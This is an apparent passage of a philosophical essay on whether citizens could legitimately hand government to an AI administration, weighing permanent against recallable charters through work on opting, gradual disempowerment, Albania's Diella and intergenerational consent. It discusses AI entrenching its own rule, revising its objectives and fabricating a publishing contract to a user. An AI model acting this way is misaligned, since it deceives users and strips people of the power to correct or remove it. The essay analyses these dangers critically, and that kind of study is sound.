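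Kangyu Wang points to a further problem that would remain even if AI systems learned to recognise hard choices. To resolve one as a person does, a system would have to change its own objectives, and he thinks current systems lack the autonomy to do that. An AI administration that could not return the hospital and clinic budgets to anyone would have to select one arbitrarily, rely on weights its engineers had chosen, or gain the power to revise its objectives. In the last case, citizens who voted for the charter because they valued its even-handedness would have no assurance that the administration would continue to value even-handedness.

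## Opting for an AI-administered life, or drifting into it

Commitment alone can't justify keeping citizens under the permanent charter, but they might still opt for it, knowingly accepting a different life and whatever values it gives them. In Ullmann-Margalit's account, opting has four features. The decision transforms the people who make it, they can't revoke it, they know both of these things and see a real alternative, and the option they reject stays with them as a shadow. We will assume for now that citizens can opt jointly.

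### The four features applied to the charters

The permanent charter would be transformative only if it changed what citizens believe and want. Better public services, such as two-week hospital waits, would not be enough, because Ullmann-Margalit says she isn't concerned with changes in people's style or standard of living. The charter might transform someone who follows politics closely and thinks of a bad law as something she should help to repeal. After 20 years without elections, she might have lost both habits. Citizens who never cared about politics might hardly change.

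The permanent charter is irrevocable by design. Citizens could still revolt, but Ullmann-Margalit counts a decision as irrevocable if going back would require too great a sacrifice. To be aware of what they are doing, voters have to believe both that human government is still workable and that the change will be deep and permanent. Whether they believe this depends on the campaign, and a government that wants a yes vote will be tempted to play down one or the other.

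People would certainly keep thinking about the rejected option for some years. If the charter lost, AI administration would become this shadow option, and after every hospital scandal somebody would say that the AI system would have caught the problem.

The recallable charter fails the second test because citizens can vote to take the powers back. It resembles Ullmann-Margalit's advice for avoiding the need to opt. In her example, a professor is offered a chair in a country she has never visited. She might teach there for a term, then spend a year there with her family. By the time she decides for good, she may no longer be opting.

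### When recall exists only on paper

Like the professor's trial year, the recallable charter works as a trial only if going back remains possible. Suppose the country has 100,000 trained administrators when it adopts the charter, and would need at least 40,000 to govern itself again. If 8 per cent leave each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after *n* years is 100,000 × 0.92ⁿ. That is about 43,400 after ten years and just under 40,000 after 11. Recall therefore stops being practical in the eleventh year, without a vote or any change in the law.

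The real date would be less exact. Retired officials could come back, but those who stayed might have forgotten how to run a benefits office without the AI system. Supporters could also argue that a system able to run a ministry could train people to run one, which is true if the system would help people trying to remove it.

By then citizens could no longer revoke the charter they had adopted as recallable, but they still wouldn't have opted for it. To opt, people have to know when they decide that the choice is irrevocable, and these voters thought they could go back. They drifted into an AI-administered life unless they foresaw the loss of skills.

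| | Permanent charter | Recallable charter, skills kept | Recallable charter, skills lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it transform citizens' values? | Probably, for many | Perhaps, over time | Probably, for many |
| Is it irrevocable? | Yes | No | Yes, in practice |
| Did voters know how permanent it was? | Yes, if the campaign was honest | Yes | No |
| Does the rejected option stay in view? | For a generation or two | Yes, whenever people debate recall | Less each year |
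| What have citizens done? | Opted | Made a large but ordinary decision | Drifted |

A country could keep its administrative skills by leaving one province under human government, or by having staff run every service without AI for a month each year. Both would be expensive and, if the AI system is better at the work, would give some citizens worse service. A finance ministry looking for savings would probably cut them first.

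### Who would remember self-government

A pianist who could have been a mathematician remembers the choice for the rest of her life, but a country outlives the people who voted on its choice. Seventy years after the referendum, the youngest of those voters would be 88, and nearly everyone else would know about elections only from school. If the AI system ran the schools, it would influence what children learned about elections.

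Without self-government as a standard, citizens could compare this year's hospital waits with last year's, but they would struggle to say whether they would be better off governing themselves.

People who live differently can remind a society that there is an alternative. East Germans could watch West German television, and those who defected knew there was somewhere to go. If neighbouring countries still held elections, citizens under the charter could see what elections were like. Elected town councils would help even more, because people would still get some practice at arguing about a budget and losing. But if every country adopted a similar charter, and towns gave up their councils too, people would know about the alternative mainly from archives.

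### When AI rule looks inevitable

Suppose that by the time of the referendum, most citizens believe AI will govern every country within ten years whatever they do. They know the change is enormous but believe they have no choice, so in Ullmann-Margalit's sense they are converting. If they also came to condemn the whole era of elected government as corrupt, not just less efficient, they would fit her description closely.

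Citizens who believe they have no workable alternative to government by AI might be right. If countries run by AI would bankrupt any country that held out, citizens who saw this would not be deceiving themselves. But when people expect human government to end, they can help to bring that about. A ministry that expects to close will stop hiring, and in a few years it may be unable to manage without AI.

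Citizens may also have avoided having to opt by persuading themselves that AI rule is inevitable, as Ullmann-Margalit suspects people do. One way to check is to ask a supporter how she would vote if the handover were avoidable. If she would still vote for it, she has reasons that don't depend on its being inevitable.

### One service at a time

A country could also reach an AI-administered life without a referendum. Public bodies already use AI for particular tasks when they buy goods and services. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) describes how Romania uses it to search and convert documents, Brazil to detect fraud, and Portugal's Court of Auditors to help with audits. Each decision to use AI in this way is too small to warrant a referendum, but after several hundred of them, people may be making very few public decisions themselves.

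*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains how people could drift into losing control even if no AI system ever seized power. States and economies serve people partly because of explicit controls such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they depend on people to take part. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed, and it needs officials and soldiers, who may refuse an outrageous order. If AI does most of the work, the government loses much of its reason to look after its citizens, and fewer people are in a position to refuse its orders.

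The changes also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can press for laws that favour its use, and a culture increasingly produced by AI can make those laws seem normal. Each ministry that replaces its staff with AI may be acting sensibly, because the AI is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes.

This is close to what Ullmann-Margalit means by drifting, but it is harder to avoid. Some drifters ignore plain signs of where they are heading, but an official who automates parking permits may see none. She knows what her own office has automated, but it may be nobody's job to add up what all the offices have done.

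One objection is that citizens would keep the vote and could stop the process at any point. Kulveit and colleagues think that voting has worked partly because governments also needed people in other ways. No country has yet tested how well voting works without that need, so their argument is a forecast. Some evidence suggests that governments can reverse a single step. Brojka reports that public bodies in the Netherlands and other EU countries used AI to screen people for social aid, and that it discriminated against some of them. Officials found out how the system had reached its answers and later removed it. Removing a system is easier while staff still know how to assess claims themselves and other services don't depend on its results.

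### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, unveiled Diella, an AI "minister", on 11 September 2025. Its announced job was to oversee public procurement, and its avatar is a woman in traditional Albanian costume. The European Union's institute for security studies describes Albania as the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet (EUISS, 2025). Diella started as a chatbot that the state's information technology agency built with Microsoft and OpenAI technology, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

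A week after the announcement, the avatar appeared on screens in parliament and gave a speech. DW quotes it as saying, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in a parliament of 140, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Diella's appointment was a smaller step in law than it appeared. Thirty-nine opposition members asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the decrees behind it. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026, so the decrees remain in force. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports the court's view that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers.

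The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform for processing procurement data, with no legal capacity. It is not a minister in the legal sense, so the rules on who may become one don't apply to it. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. DW notes that Rama holds direct responsibility for the virtual minister.

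It is harder to tell how much procurement work AI does in Albania. In a speech on the Albanian Government's website, Rama said the country was at an advanced stage of moving the whole process to AI, and that much of the work no longer involved people. He added that anyone could audit each step and that a human commission would still make the final decision. But Brojka understood in May 2026 that the information technology agency would buy a separate system for procurement, and thought the announcement about Diella bordered on public relations. By September, investigators were looking into an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that built Diella, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

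Albania has not opted for an AI-administered life. Its government could drop Diella tomorrow, and the appointment can hardly have changed many Albanians' values. The appointment was a small step that looked big, so it isn't a case of drifting either, which involves taking a big step without noticing its size.

The less famous 2024 amendments to Albania's procurement law are a better place to look for drift. They allow AI to help draft requests for proposals, support electronic auctions, freeze and unfreeze a tender after a complaint, and monitor contracts. Brojka found that the amendments don't specify how to monitor the systems or which institution will be liable when something goes wrong. A procurement expert Brojka interviewed wanted officials trained so that human knowledge would not be "lost to unquestioned automated use of AI".

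The court's ruling offers limited protection against this. If a law gave a minister's powers to an AI system, judges could strike it down. But if a commission keeps all its powers and approves whatever the system recommends, no legal transfer takes place, and it is less clear what anyone could challenge.

### The illusion of opting

Ji worries about the opposite case, where people seem to make a momentous choice while losing the ability to make one. One of Ji's examples is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between 12-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work and then offered him a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It named a place in his town where he could meet an agent and sign. He prepared carefully and went, but the chatbot had made up both the contract and the meeting. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train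 to the company's office to ask for an explanation.

Ji thinks false information was only part of the harm, because the chatbot had also changed what the man thought his life could become. A student who chooses computer science because of AI can be in a similar position even if nobody lies to her. AI makes the career look attractive while changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get.

According to Ji, people facing such decisions need a "meta-capacity", the ability to form, test, revise and contest possible futures. The idea is adapted from the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai, and people develop this ability through institutions, role models and chances to experiment. AI advice may leave a student with many options but less of this ability. Ji argues that the usual safeguards come too late. For example, a rejected applicant may have a right to learn what she would have to change to get in,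 but that presupposes that she should want to get in.

The same thing could happen in the charter referendum. Voters might ask AI systems to explain the drafts and forecast hospital waits. Turnout could be 90 per cent, and every voter could feel she was making the biggest decision of her life. But if all the advice treated the vote as a question about services, few voters might consider what kind of citizens they would become.

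Ji proposes three requirements for AI used in decisions like these. The first, existential honesty, is that a system should make clear what it can't predict and which values its recommendation assumes. A forecast of shorter waits should therefore not imply that waiting times matter most.

The second, ecological rationality, means fitting advice to people's circumstances. A lawyer can compare a chatbot's summary of the charter with her colleagues' opinions, while someone without such contacts may have only the summary. Ji thinks the danger is greatest for disadvantaged people, because a mistake would hurt them most.

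The last requirement, counterfactual reparation, is that institutions keep records of the assumptions behind a recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and help them return to paths they gave up because of bad advice. For a country, this could mean publishing the forecasts voters relied on and paying to keep a civil service in reserve.

Ji reads converting as coerced, which is a stronger condition than Ullmann-Margalit's. Hers is that the convert feels there is no other way. This weaker condition suits the charter better, because citizens could persuade one another that AI rule is inevitable without anyone forcing them. It also fits the rest of Ji's argument better, since Ji allows that people under the illusion of opting may feel no force.

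A more serious objection is that all advisers frame choices. Parents, teachers, newspapers and political parties all influence which futures seem possible, and people have always made large decisions under such influence. Ji accepts this but thinks AI poses a distinctive danger, "algorithmic compression". AI can turn many loose influences, which a person could revise over time, into a single path that looks settled before she has understood its drawbacks or the alternatives.

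This is a difference of degree, and Ji supports it with examples rather than measurements. A village with one priest and one newspaper could also compress a young person's future, and a chatbot might tell her about careers that nobody there had mentioned. Disadvantaged people may therefore have the most to gain from AI advice as well as the most to lose.

Ji's worry is more convincing for the charter. Parents and teachers disagree with one another, but millions of voters might consult the same three or four AI systems, so a slant in one of them could move many votes in the same direction. The companies offering the advice might also hope to sell the country the AI that would administer it. Voters can allow for a company's interest if they know about it. They would be better protected if they knew who had built their adviser, could compare it with rivals, and had a year or two to think. The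 objection shows that framing doesn't by itself spoil a choice, but it gives no reason to drop Ji's requirements.

### Delegation

Citizens may support the charter simply because they are tired of making hard decisions. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein describe several strategies people use to avoid such decisions, including following a rule, taking small steps, picking at random and delegating to someone else. People should choose among these strategies by considering the burden of deciding and the number and seriousness of the mistakes they expect, although no single scale measures both.

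Someone who delegates passes most of the burden of thinking to another person. In one of the essay's examples, an economist who hates deciding where to have lunch asks his friend to choose. Legislatures delegate to agencies when they lack information or time, when they can't agree, or when they would prefer someone else to take the blame. On one view, government itself is a delegation from citizens. Supporters of the charter could therefore say that it only changes the delegate.

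We can test that claim against the essay's conditions for delegating. Delegating makes sense when people would decide badly or find deciding very burdensome, when they can't write a workable rule instead, and when a trustworthy delegate is available who would do at least as well. They also need some control over the delegate, such as treating it as an adviser or being able to overrule it. Usually they can end the arrangement, and a delegate that knows this may need no other supervision.

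Delegation can also be an abdication of responsibility. The essay's example is a legislator who relies on experts to make value judgements about environmental protection. The risk is greater in technical fields, where outsiders may not notice that a delegate's decision depends on a value judgement. Chang's Parity Model would reduce this risk by returning some of those decisions to people.

The recallable charter could meet these conditions if recall remains practical and people still make the main value judgements. Under the permanent charter, citizens could not end the delegation, so they would have to trust the AI system far more than an elected government, which they can replace after a few years.

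The essay recommends small, reversible steps when people lack reliable information and have reason to fear bad surprises. It cites experiments by the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region. They could drill wells, improve the care of cattle or immunise children. Most participants eventually caused a disaster because they had not foreseen how one change would affect everything else. The few who succeeded took small, reversible steps.

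This is good advice for a country that is considering AI administration, but people also drift by small steps. The essay recognises this problem in private life, where a smoker may find each cigarette worth having and still ruin her health. She may do better to adopt a rule in advance, such as smoking only after dinner.

A country could combine small steps with a rule of this kind. It could hand over one service at a time, and only after staff had run the previous one unaided for a month. It could also require a new referendum once AI systems made a third of public decisions. At that point people would still run most of the government, and citizens would have seen enough of AI administration to judge it. Officials would have to enforce the rule even in a busy year, when skipping one month's practice would seem harmless.

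## Who is bound when a society remakes its values

However carefully a country approaches the AI charter, some citizens will vote against it, and others will be too young to vote or not yet born. The AI system will govern all of them. When supporters say "We will become people who value this", they are speaking for these people too, and it isn't obvious what gives supporters the right to do that.

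### Citizens who voted no

Suppose the recallable charter passes with 60 per cent of the vote, and every supporter has put her will behind its even-handedness. Nadia voted no. Because people can create will-based reasons only for themselves, her neighbours' commitments don't give her any such reasons. Chang mentions in a footnote that members of a secret club might jointly stipulate what a word means. Even if citizens could jointly create reasons in a similar way, Nadia hasn't taken part in doing so.

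Nadia may still be obliged to obey. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that people disagree in good faith about justice and rights but have to act together anyway. He calls giving every vote equal weight "a way of respecting persons" (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*). If Nadia ignored the result because she was sure she was right, she would be treating her judgement as worth more than her neighbours'.

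Ronald Dworkin held that a member of a political community shares in its acts even if she voted against them, much as a player shares in her team's defeat. But a player who argued for different tactics doesn't have to think the coach's tactics were good. Kis (2009), in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, builds on Dworkin's work to set two conditions for collective self-government. Citizens must rule their officials "in the final analysis", and the community must treat each citizen with equal concern and respect. Under the recallable charter, Nadia could still be a partner in governing, because she and her neighbours could dismiss the AI system. Under the permanent charter, nobody could dismiss it, so neither she nor the people who voted yes would still be partners in governing.

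### Obeying and valuing

Suppose Nadia does have an obligation to obey. She pays her taxes and accepts the AI system's rulings, and she can do both while thinking the charter is a disgrace. Valuing the charter would take more than obedience. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, whose account Chang discusses, describes valuing a relationship as a mix of beliefs, dispositions to treat certain things as reasons, and susceptibility to certain emotions. Someone who valued the charter in this way would think it was good, give weight to its survival when making decisions, and feel relieved when it survived a recall vote. Nadia can't produce these states just by deciding to, so it wouldn't make sense to require them by law.

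Chang wonders whether Scheffler makes valuing too passive, and suggests that one important kind of valuing may be an act of will. If so, Nadia could choose to start valuing the charter, but other people could not make that choice for her by voting.

The result of the vote doesn't itself give Nadia a reason to value the charter either, just as a bribe doesn't give someone a reason to admire a bad painting. It might be evidence that the charter is good, since some of her neighbours know more about hospitals than she does, and perhaps she should think again. But an opinion poll would have given her the same evidence, and a vote differs from a poll only in having authority over how she acts.

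Democracies rely on people obeying laws they don't value. When a party loses a vote on income tax, its members pay the tax and keep campaigning against it. If losing obliged them to value the tax, nobody would be left to argue for repeal, and the majority would be less likely to discover a mistake.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Nadia at least had a vote, but her eight-year-old daughter didn't, and her grandchildren will be born into a country that has already decided. Jefferson argued in *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)* that one generation has no right to bind another.

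Jefferson starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its produce without owning it outright. A landowner's right to his fields ends when he dies, and his heirs hold them under the laws of their society, so he has no natural right to make the next occupant pay his debts. If he had, he could use up several generations' produce in his own lifetime. Jefferson thinks a society has only the combined rights of its members, so it can't bind its successors either. The law can make an heir pay within a society, but no authority stands above two successive generations, which he compares to two independent nations.

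Jefferson used the French naturalist Buffon's table of deaths to work out how long a law can last. The table showed that half of the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

People now live longer. Suppose everyone in the charter country lives to 84, people can vote from 18, and there are equal numbers at every age. Half the adults alive at the referendum would be dead after 33 years. But only 60 per cent of them voted for the charter. If supporters are spread evenly across the ages, their share of the electorate after *t* years is

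0.6 × (1 − *t*/66)

After 11 years, the adults who voted for the charter are no longer a majority. In the earlier example of departing officials, the country lost the ability to take back its powers after about 11 years too.

Later citizens can repeal laws they dislike, but Jefferson argues that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent" to having laws expire. He says people can't all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribery get in the way. Citizens who want to keep a law only have to prevent its repeal, while those who want to end it have to organise a majority. The recallable charter has this problem because it stays in force if citizens do nothing. A charter that lapsed unless citizens renewed it would require its supporters to organise the majority instead. With a renewal vote every ten years, everyone would have had a chance to vote on it by the age of 28.

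James Madison's objections to Jefferson were mainly practical, according to Tremmel's *Constitutions as non tyrannical contracts*, and he warned of instability if governments kept expiring. In the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the legal scholar Ilan Wurman describes another of Madison's replies, that the living owe a debt for the improvements the dead made and they benefit from. Citizens who inherited excellent AI-run hospitals might well owe something to the people who paid for them. But people can usually repay a debt, for instance by keeping the hospitals in good order for the next generation, and it is hard to see why they would owe permanent obedience.

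Jefferson's own rule is also less fair than it looks, because it protects each new majority from rule by the dead but does little for individuals who never had a say. A woman who turns 21 the day after a law passes has agreed to it no more than someone born 20 years later, yet the rule lets the law bind her for up to 19 years.

### Binding oneself and binding others

Supporters of the permanent charter might answer that the country is binding only itself. Citizens who know that a demagogue could talk them into something disastrous might bind themselves to the AI system, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens.

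The idea is old in constitutional thought. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) quotes Spinoza, who compared a state's fundamental laws to Ulysses' order to keep him tied to the mast. Spinoza argued that judges who refuse a king's unlawful command are obeying his permanent decrees, just as the crew obeyed Ulysses by ignoring his pleas to be untied.

The political theorist Stephen Holmes gave constitutional self-binding its best-known modern defence in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). He asks how government by consent can be compatible with a constitution that pre-empts later consent. As Kis explains his answer, people can't decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure, and they can't use a procedure that is always up for revision. By making the procedure hard to change, the founders enable later generations to govern themselves. Holmes compares constitutional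 rules to rules of grammar, which make speech possible.

This is a good argument for fixing the date of elections, but it doesn't justify the permanent charter, which would leave the people bound by it with no say.

Elster had once been more sympathetic to self-binding. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), he suggested that regular elections were a way for voters to guard against their own impulsiveness. By 2000 he thought he had exaggerated the likeness between a person and a society. Some part of a divided person can plan ahead and restrain the rest, but no group in a society has an inherent claim to that role, because society has "neither an ego nor an id". When he reconsidered constitutions, he saw that some of the people who write them may be binding others.

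Elster also doubted whether constitutions can bind anyone. Ulysses had a mast and a crew to restrain him, but a society has almost nothing outside itself to hold it to a promise. People who dislike a constitution can amend or ignore it. An AI system that ran the police and the payroll might be strong enough to hold citizens to the permanent charter. It would then matter much more that most of them had never agreed to it.

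One of Waldron's two objections to the comparison with Ulysses is that the enchanted Ulysses has lost his judgement, while a later majority that votes differently may simply have reconsidered. Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, and he starts his essay *Ulysses Unbound*, which shares its title with Elster's book, from that question. In the story they know because Ulysses has told them beforehand what the Sirens will do to him. Nobody can say in the same way that citizens will have sound judgement in 2030 but will have lost it by 2060.

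Waldron also points out that Ulysses' crew had exact instructions, whereas constitutional judges have to interpret abstract principles. An AI system would have to decide, perhaps for centuries, what "even-handed" meant in cases the voters never imagined. Waldron thinks a delay would be enough to guard against a sudden panic. The recallable charter could require two recall votes a year apart, which would give citizens time to recover from a demagogue's influence without binding them permanently.

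Kis replies that Waldron's objections would also count against elected parliaments, an institution Waldron accepts. Representatives are a tiny part of the population, often disagree with the majority, and are supposed to use their own judgement. Kis argues that even calm, public-spirited people can have good reason to tie themselves to a procedure if it is more likely than the alternatives to lead to correct decisions and if they keep adequate control over whoever acts for them.

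A very capable AI administrator might meet the condition about correct decisions. Only the recallable charter could meet the condition about control.

Holding a referendum first doesn't solve this problem. Waldron objects that people could vote for an undemocratic policy without making it democratic, as González-Ricoy (2013) reports in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*. González-Ricoy defends self-binding against this objection, at least for constitutional rights that meet certain conditions. The permanent charter is harder to defend because it would end all voting on public decisions.

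Waldron need not allow the permanent charter, even if a majority wants it. Estlund takes Waldron's central claim to be that reasonable disagreement runs too deep for anyone to justify limiting majority rule. The permanent charter would limit every majority after the first, and a later majority is as entitled to decide as the present one.

### Eighty per cent approval

Spinoza adds that Ulysses thanked his crew afterwards. If the country's grandchildren were grateful for the charter, supporters could say the vote was made on their behalf. But the ropes held Ulysses still without changing what he wanted, so he judged his order by the same values he had when he gave it. If the ropes had also made him like being tied up, his gratitude would be poor evidence that tying him up had been a good idea.

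Imagine two countries that were alike until one of them adopted the charter. Thirty years later, researchers survey both.

| | Approve of their own system | Would rather have the other |
|---|---|---|
| Country that adopted the AI charter | 80% | 20% |
| Country that kept elected government | 80% | 20% |

A supporter of the charter who saw only the top row might say the citizens had proved her right, and a supporter of elections could say the same about the bottom row. If each result justified the system that produced it, each country would have been right whichever system it chose.

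A traveller who knew only that someone from one of these countries approved of her government could not guess which country she came from, because the odds would be 0.8/0.8, or one to one. One system may be much better than the other, but equal approval doesn't show which.

The reluctant father had the same trouble, since he would have been glad whichever choice he made. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) discuss this problem for lawmakers, who often ask whether a policy makes people better off in their own judgement. Asking this respects people's views, but the question has no single answer when a policy changes people deeply and they might be happy either way. Paul and Sunstein suggest, as Sunstein did in discussing opting, that welfare might settle such cases, though they see serious difficulties in comparing such different lives.

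Elster had noticed the same problem in education. Some philosophers say that parents use their power over a child properly if she eventually comes to see that they were right. Elster objected in 1979 that almost any upbringing could "produce its own justification" if the parents carried it far enough.

Unequal figures would be a little more informative. If 80 per cent approved of AI government and only 55 per cent of elected government, the AI system might be governing better, or it might be better at winning people over, especially if it ran the schools. Disapproval would be much stronger evidence. If 70 per cent of people who had grown up under the charter wanted to be rid of it, despite 30 years of getting used to it, something would probably be wrong.

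### Sour grapes and respect

People who come to want only what they can have, like Elster's fox with his sour grapes, have what philosophers call *adaptive preferences*. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would do him no harm. Elster asks why we should judge a social arrangement by people's wants when the arrangement may have produced those wants. Citizens under the permanent charter who say that elections were a waste of time may have adapted their preferences in the same way.

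Telling people who grew up under the charter that they have merely adapted to it could be insulting. A 40-year-old who has lived under it all her life may have thought about it and like it. If a visitor from a country with elections told her she had merely adapted, she could reply that he likes elections because he grew up with them. Disabled people often get a similar response when they say their lives go well, although they know far more about those lives than the people who doubt them.

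Several philosophers have tried to take adaptation seriously without dismissing people in this way. Serene Khader, a philosopher whose book is discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, wants aid workers to treat oppressed people as agents making reasonable choices among limited options. She objects to portraying women in poor countries as mere victims of their culture.

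Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational. A runner who injures her knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to what she can do, but her love of swimming still counts. For Bruckner, whether an adaptive preference is good or bad depends on how the person herself appraises it. This test works well for the swimmer, who remembers running, but less well for citizens whose standards of appraisal come from schools that the AI system runs.

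Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in her life and good for her from another, if an experience has transformed her in between. A citizen who was 20 at the referendum might have had good reason then to dread becoming indifferent to politics, but have no reason at 60 to regret having become so.

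Someone could accept all this and still object to the permanent charter. The 40-year-old may be right that her life is going well, and the visitor should believe her. But her contentment doesn't show that her grandparents were entitled to take the alternatives away. Similarly, parents who bring up a daughter in their religion have no right to stop her leaving it, even if she is glad of her upbringing. The objection is about the options people have, so it doesn't require calling their values fake.

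### Schools and constitutions do it too

The charter's supporters have a better argument than an appeal to later approval. Every society shapes the values by which its members later judge it. Schools in democracies hold mock elections and teach children, without asking them first, that voting is a duty, and most grow up to agree. Americans live under a constitution ratified in the eighteenth century. If it were wrong to shape people who hadn't consented, every school and every constitution would be wrong.

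Rejecting the charter would also shape what children value. Nadia's daughter would grow up with elections and probably come to value them, so Nadia's side can't claim to be neutral while accusing the other side of indoctrination.

Raz offers a way to defend constitutions that nobody alive has chosen. *Constitutions as Living Trees* (Waluchow 2005) quotes Raz's view that old constitutions are "self-validating". They are valid because they are there, as part of their countries' practices, provided they stay within moral limits. Raz adds that this holds only if morality leaves open which form of government and which rights a constitution should contain. Waluchow agrees. A charter that had worked decently for a century might therefore have as good a claim to authority as any other old constitution, however it began.

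This defence succeeds against anyone who thinks shaping values is wrong in itself, but it helps the permanent charter less. It can't justify the charter in its early decades, before the charter has become a practice. Citizens sustain an ordinary constitution by voting under it, suing under it and arguing about what it means. Waluchow thinks charters of rights should develop this way, case by case, as the common law does. But the permanent charter could continue for a century because the AI system was still running, whatever part citizens played. If citizens had a right to govern themselves, the charter would be outside Raz's moral limits from the start.

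### Shaping that people can undo

A school in a democracy can shape a girl's values without taking away her means to resist. She learns to admire elections, but she can also read books that attack them and say in class that she agrees. She can learn about countries that are governed differently, and when she is older she can move to one or vote for a party that wants to rewrite the constitution.

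These protections work best together. Open dissent makes approval more informative, because people who approve have heard the other side. Working alternatives, such as elected town councils or a neighbouring country with a parliament, let people check critics' claims. Exit helps individuals who can't bear the system, but it is much harder for a 60-year-old with a mortgage than for a student, and it does nothing for those who stay. Recall lets citizens act together on what they have learned, and without it their dissent can be ignored.

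| | Recallable charter | Permanent charter |
|---|---|---|
| Open dissent | Can lead to a change of government | May be legal, but can't remove the AI system |
| Exit | Depends on other countries | Depends on other countries |
| Working alternatives | Citizens can insist on keeping them | Last only if the AI system maintains them |
| Recall | Yes, while people still know how to govern | No |

Some democracies also put parts of their constitutions beyond amendment. Germany's Basic Law forbids amendments that would abandon human dignity or the principle of democracy. A supporter of the permanent charter could fairly ask why the Germans of 1949 were allowed to do this and her own country isn't. One difference is that the German rule protects people's power to make later decisions. Another is that the Basic Law, unlike the permanent charter, lets the people replace it with a constitution they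 freely adopt.

A generous version of the permanent charter could guarantee free speech, open borders and elected town councils. These guarantees would make it much better, and a citizen who hated the system could leave. But if nearly everyone came to hate it, their only lawful way to end it would be to emigrate one at a time. A majority can reasonably ask Nadia to obey a decision that she may later help to reverse, but it has a much weaker claim on her obedience, or her grandchildren's, if it has made the decision irreversible.

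The recallable charter does better, but only if recall is a real possibility. A rule that 75 per cent must vote for recall would let a minority of 26 per cent bind a generation that had turned against the system. Requiring a simple majority in two votes a year apart would avoid that. Citizens would also need some idea of what they were choosing between, and younger voters would have learned it at school. A country should therefore make the curriculum and the counting of the recall vote among the last things it hands over to an AI administration.
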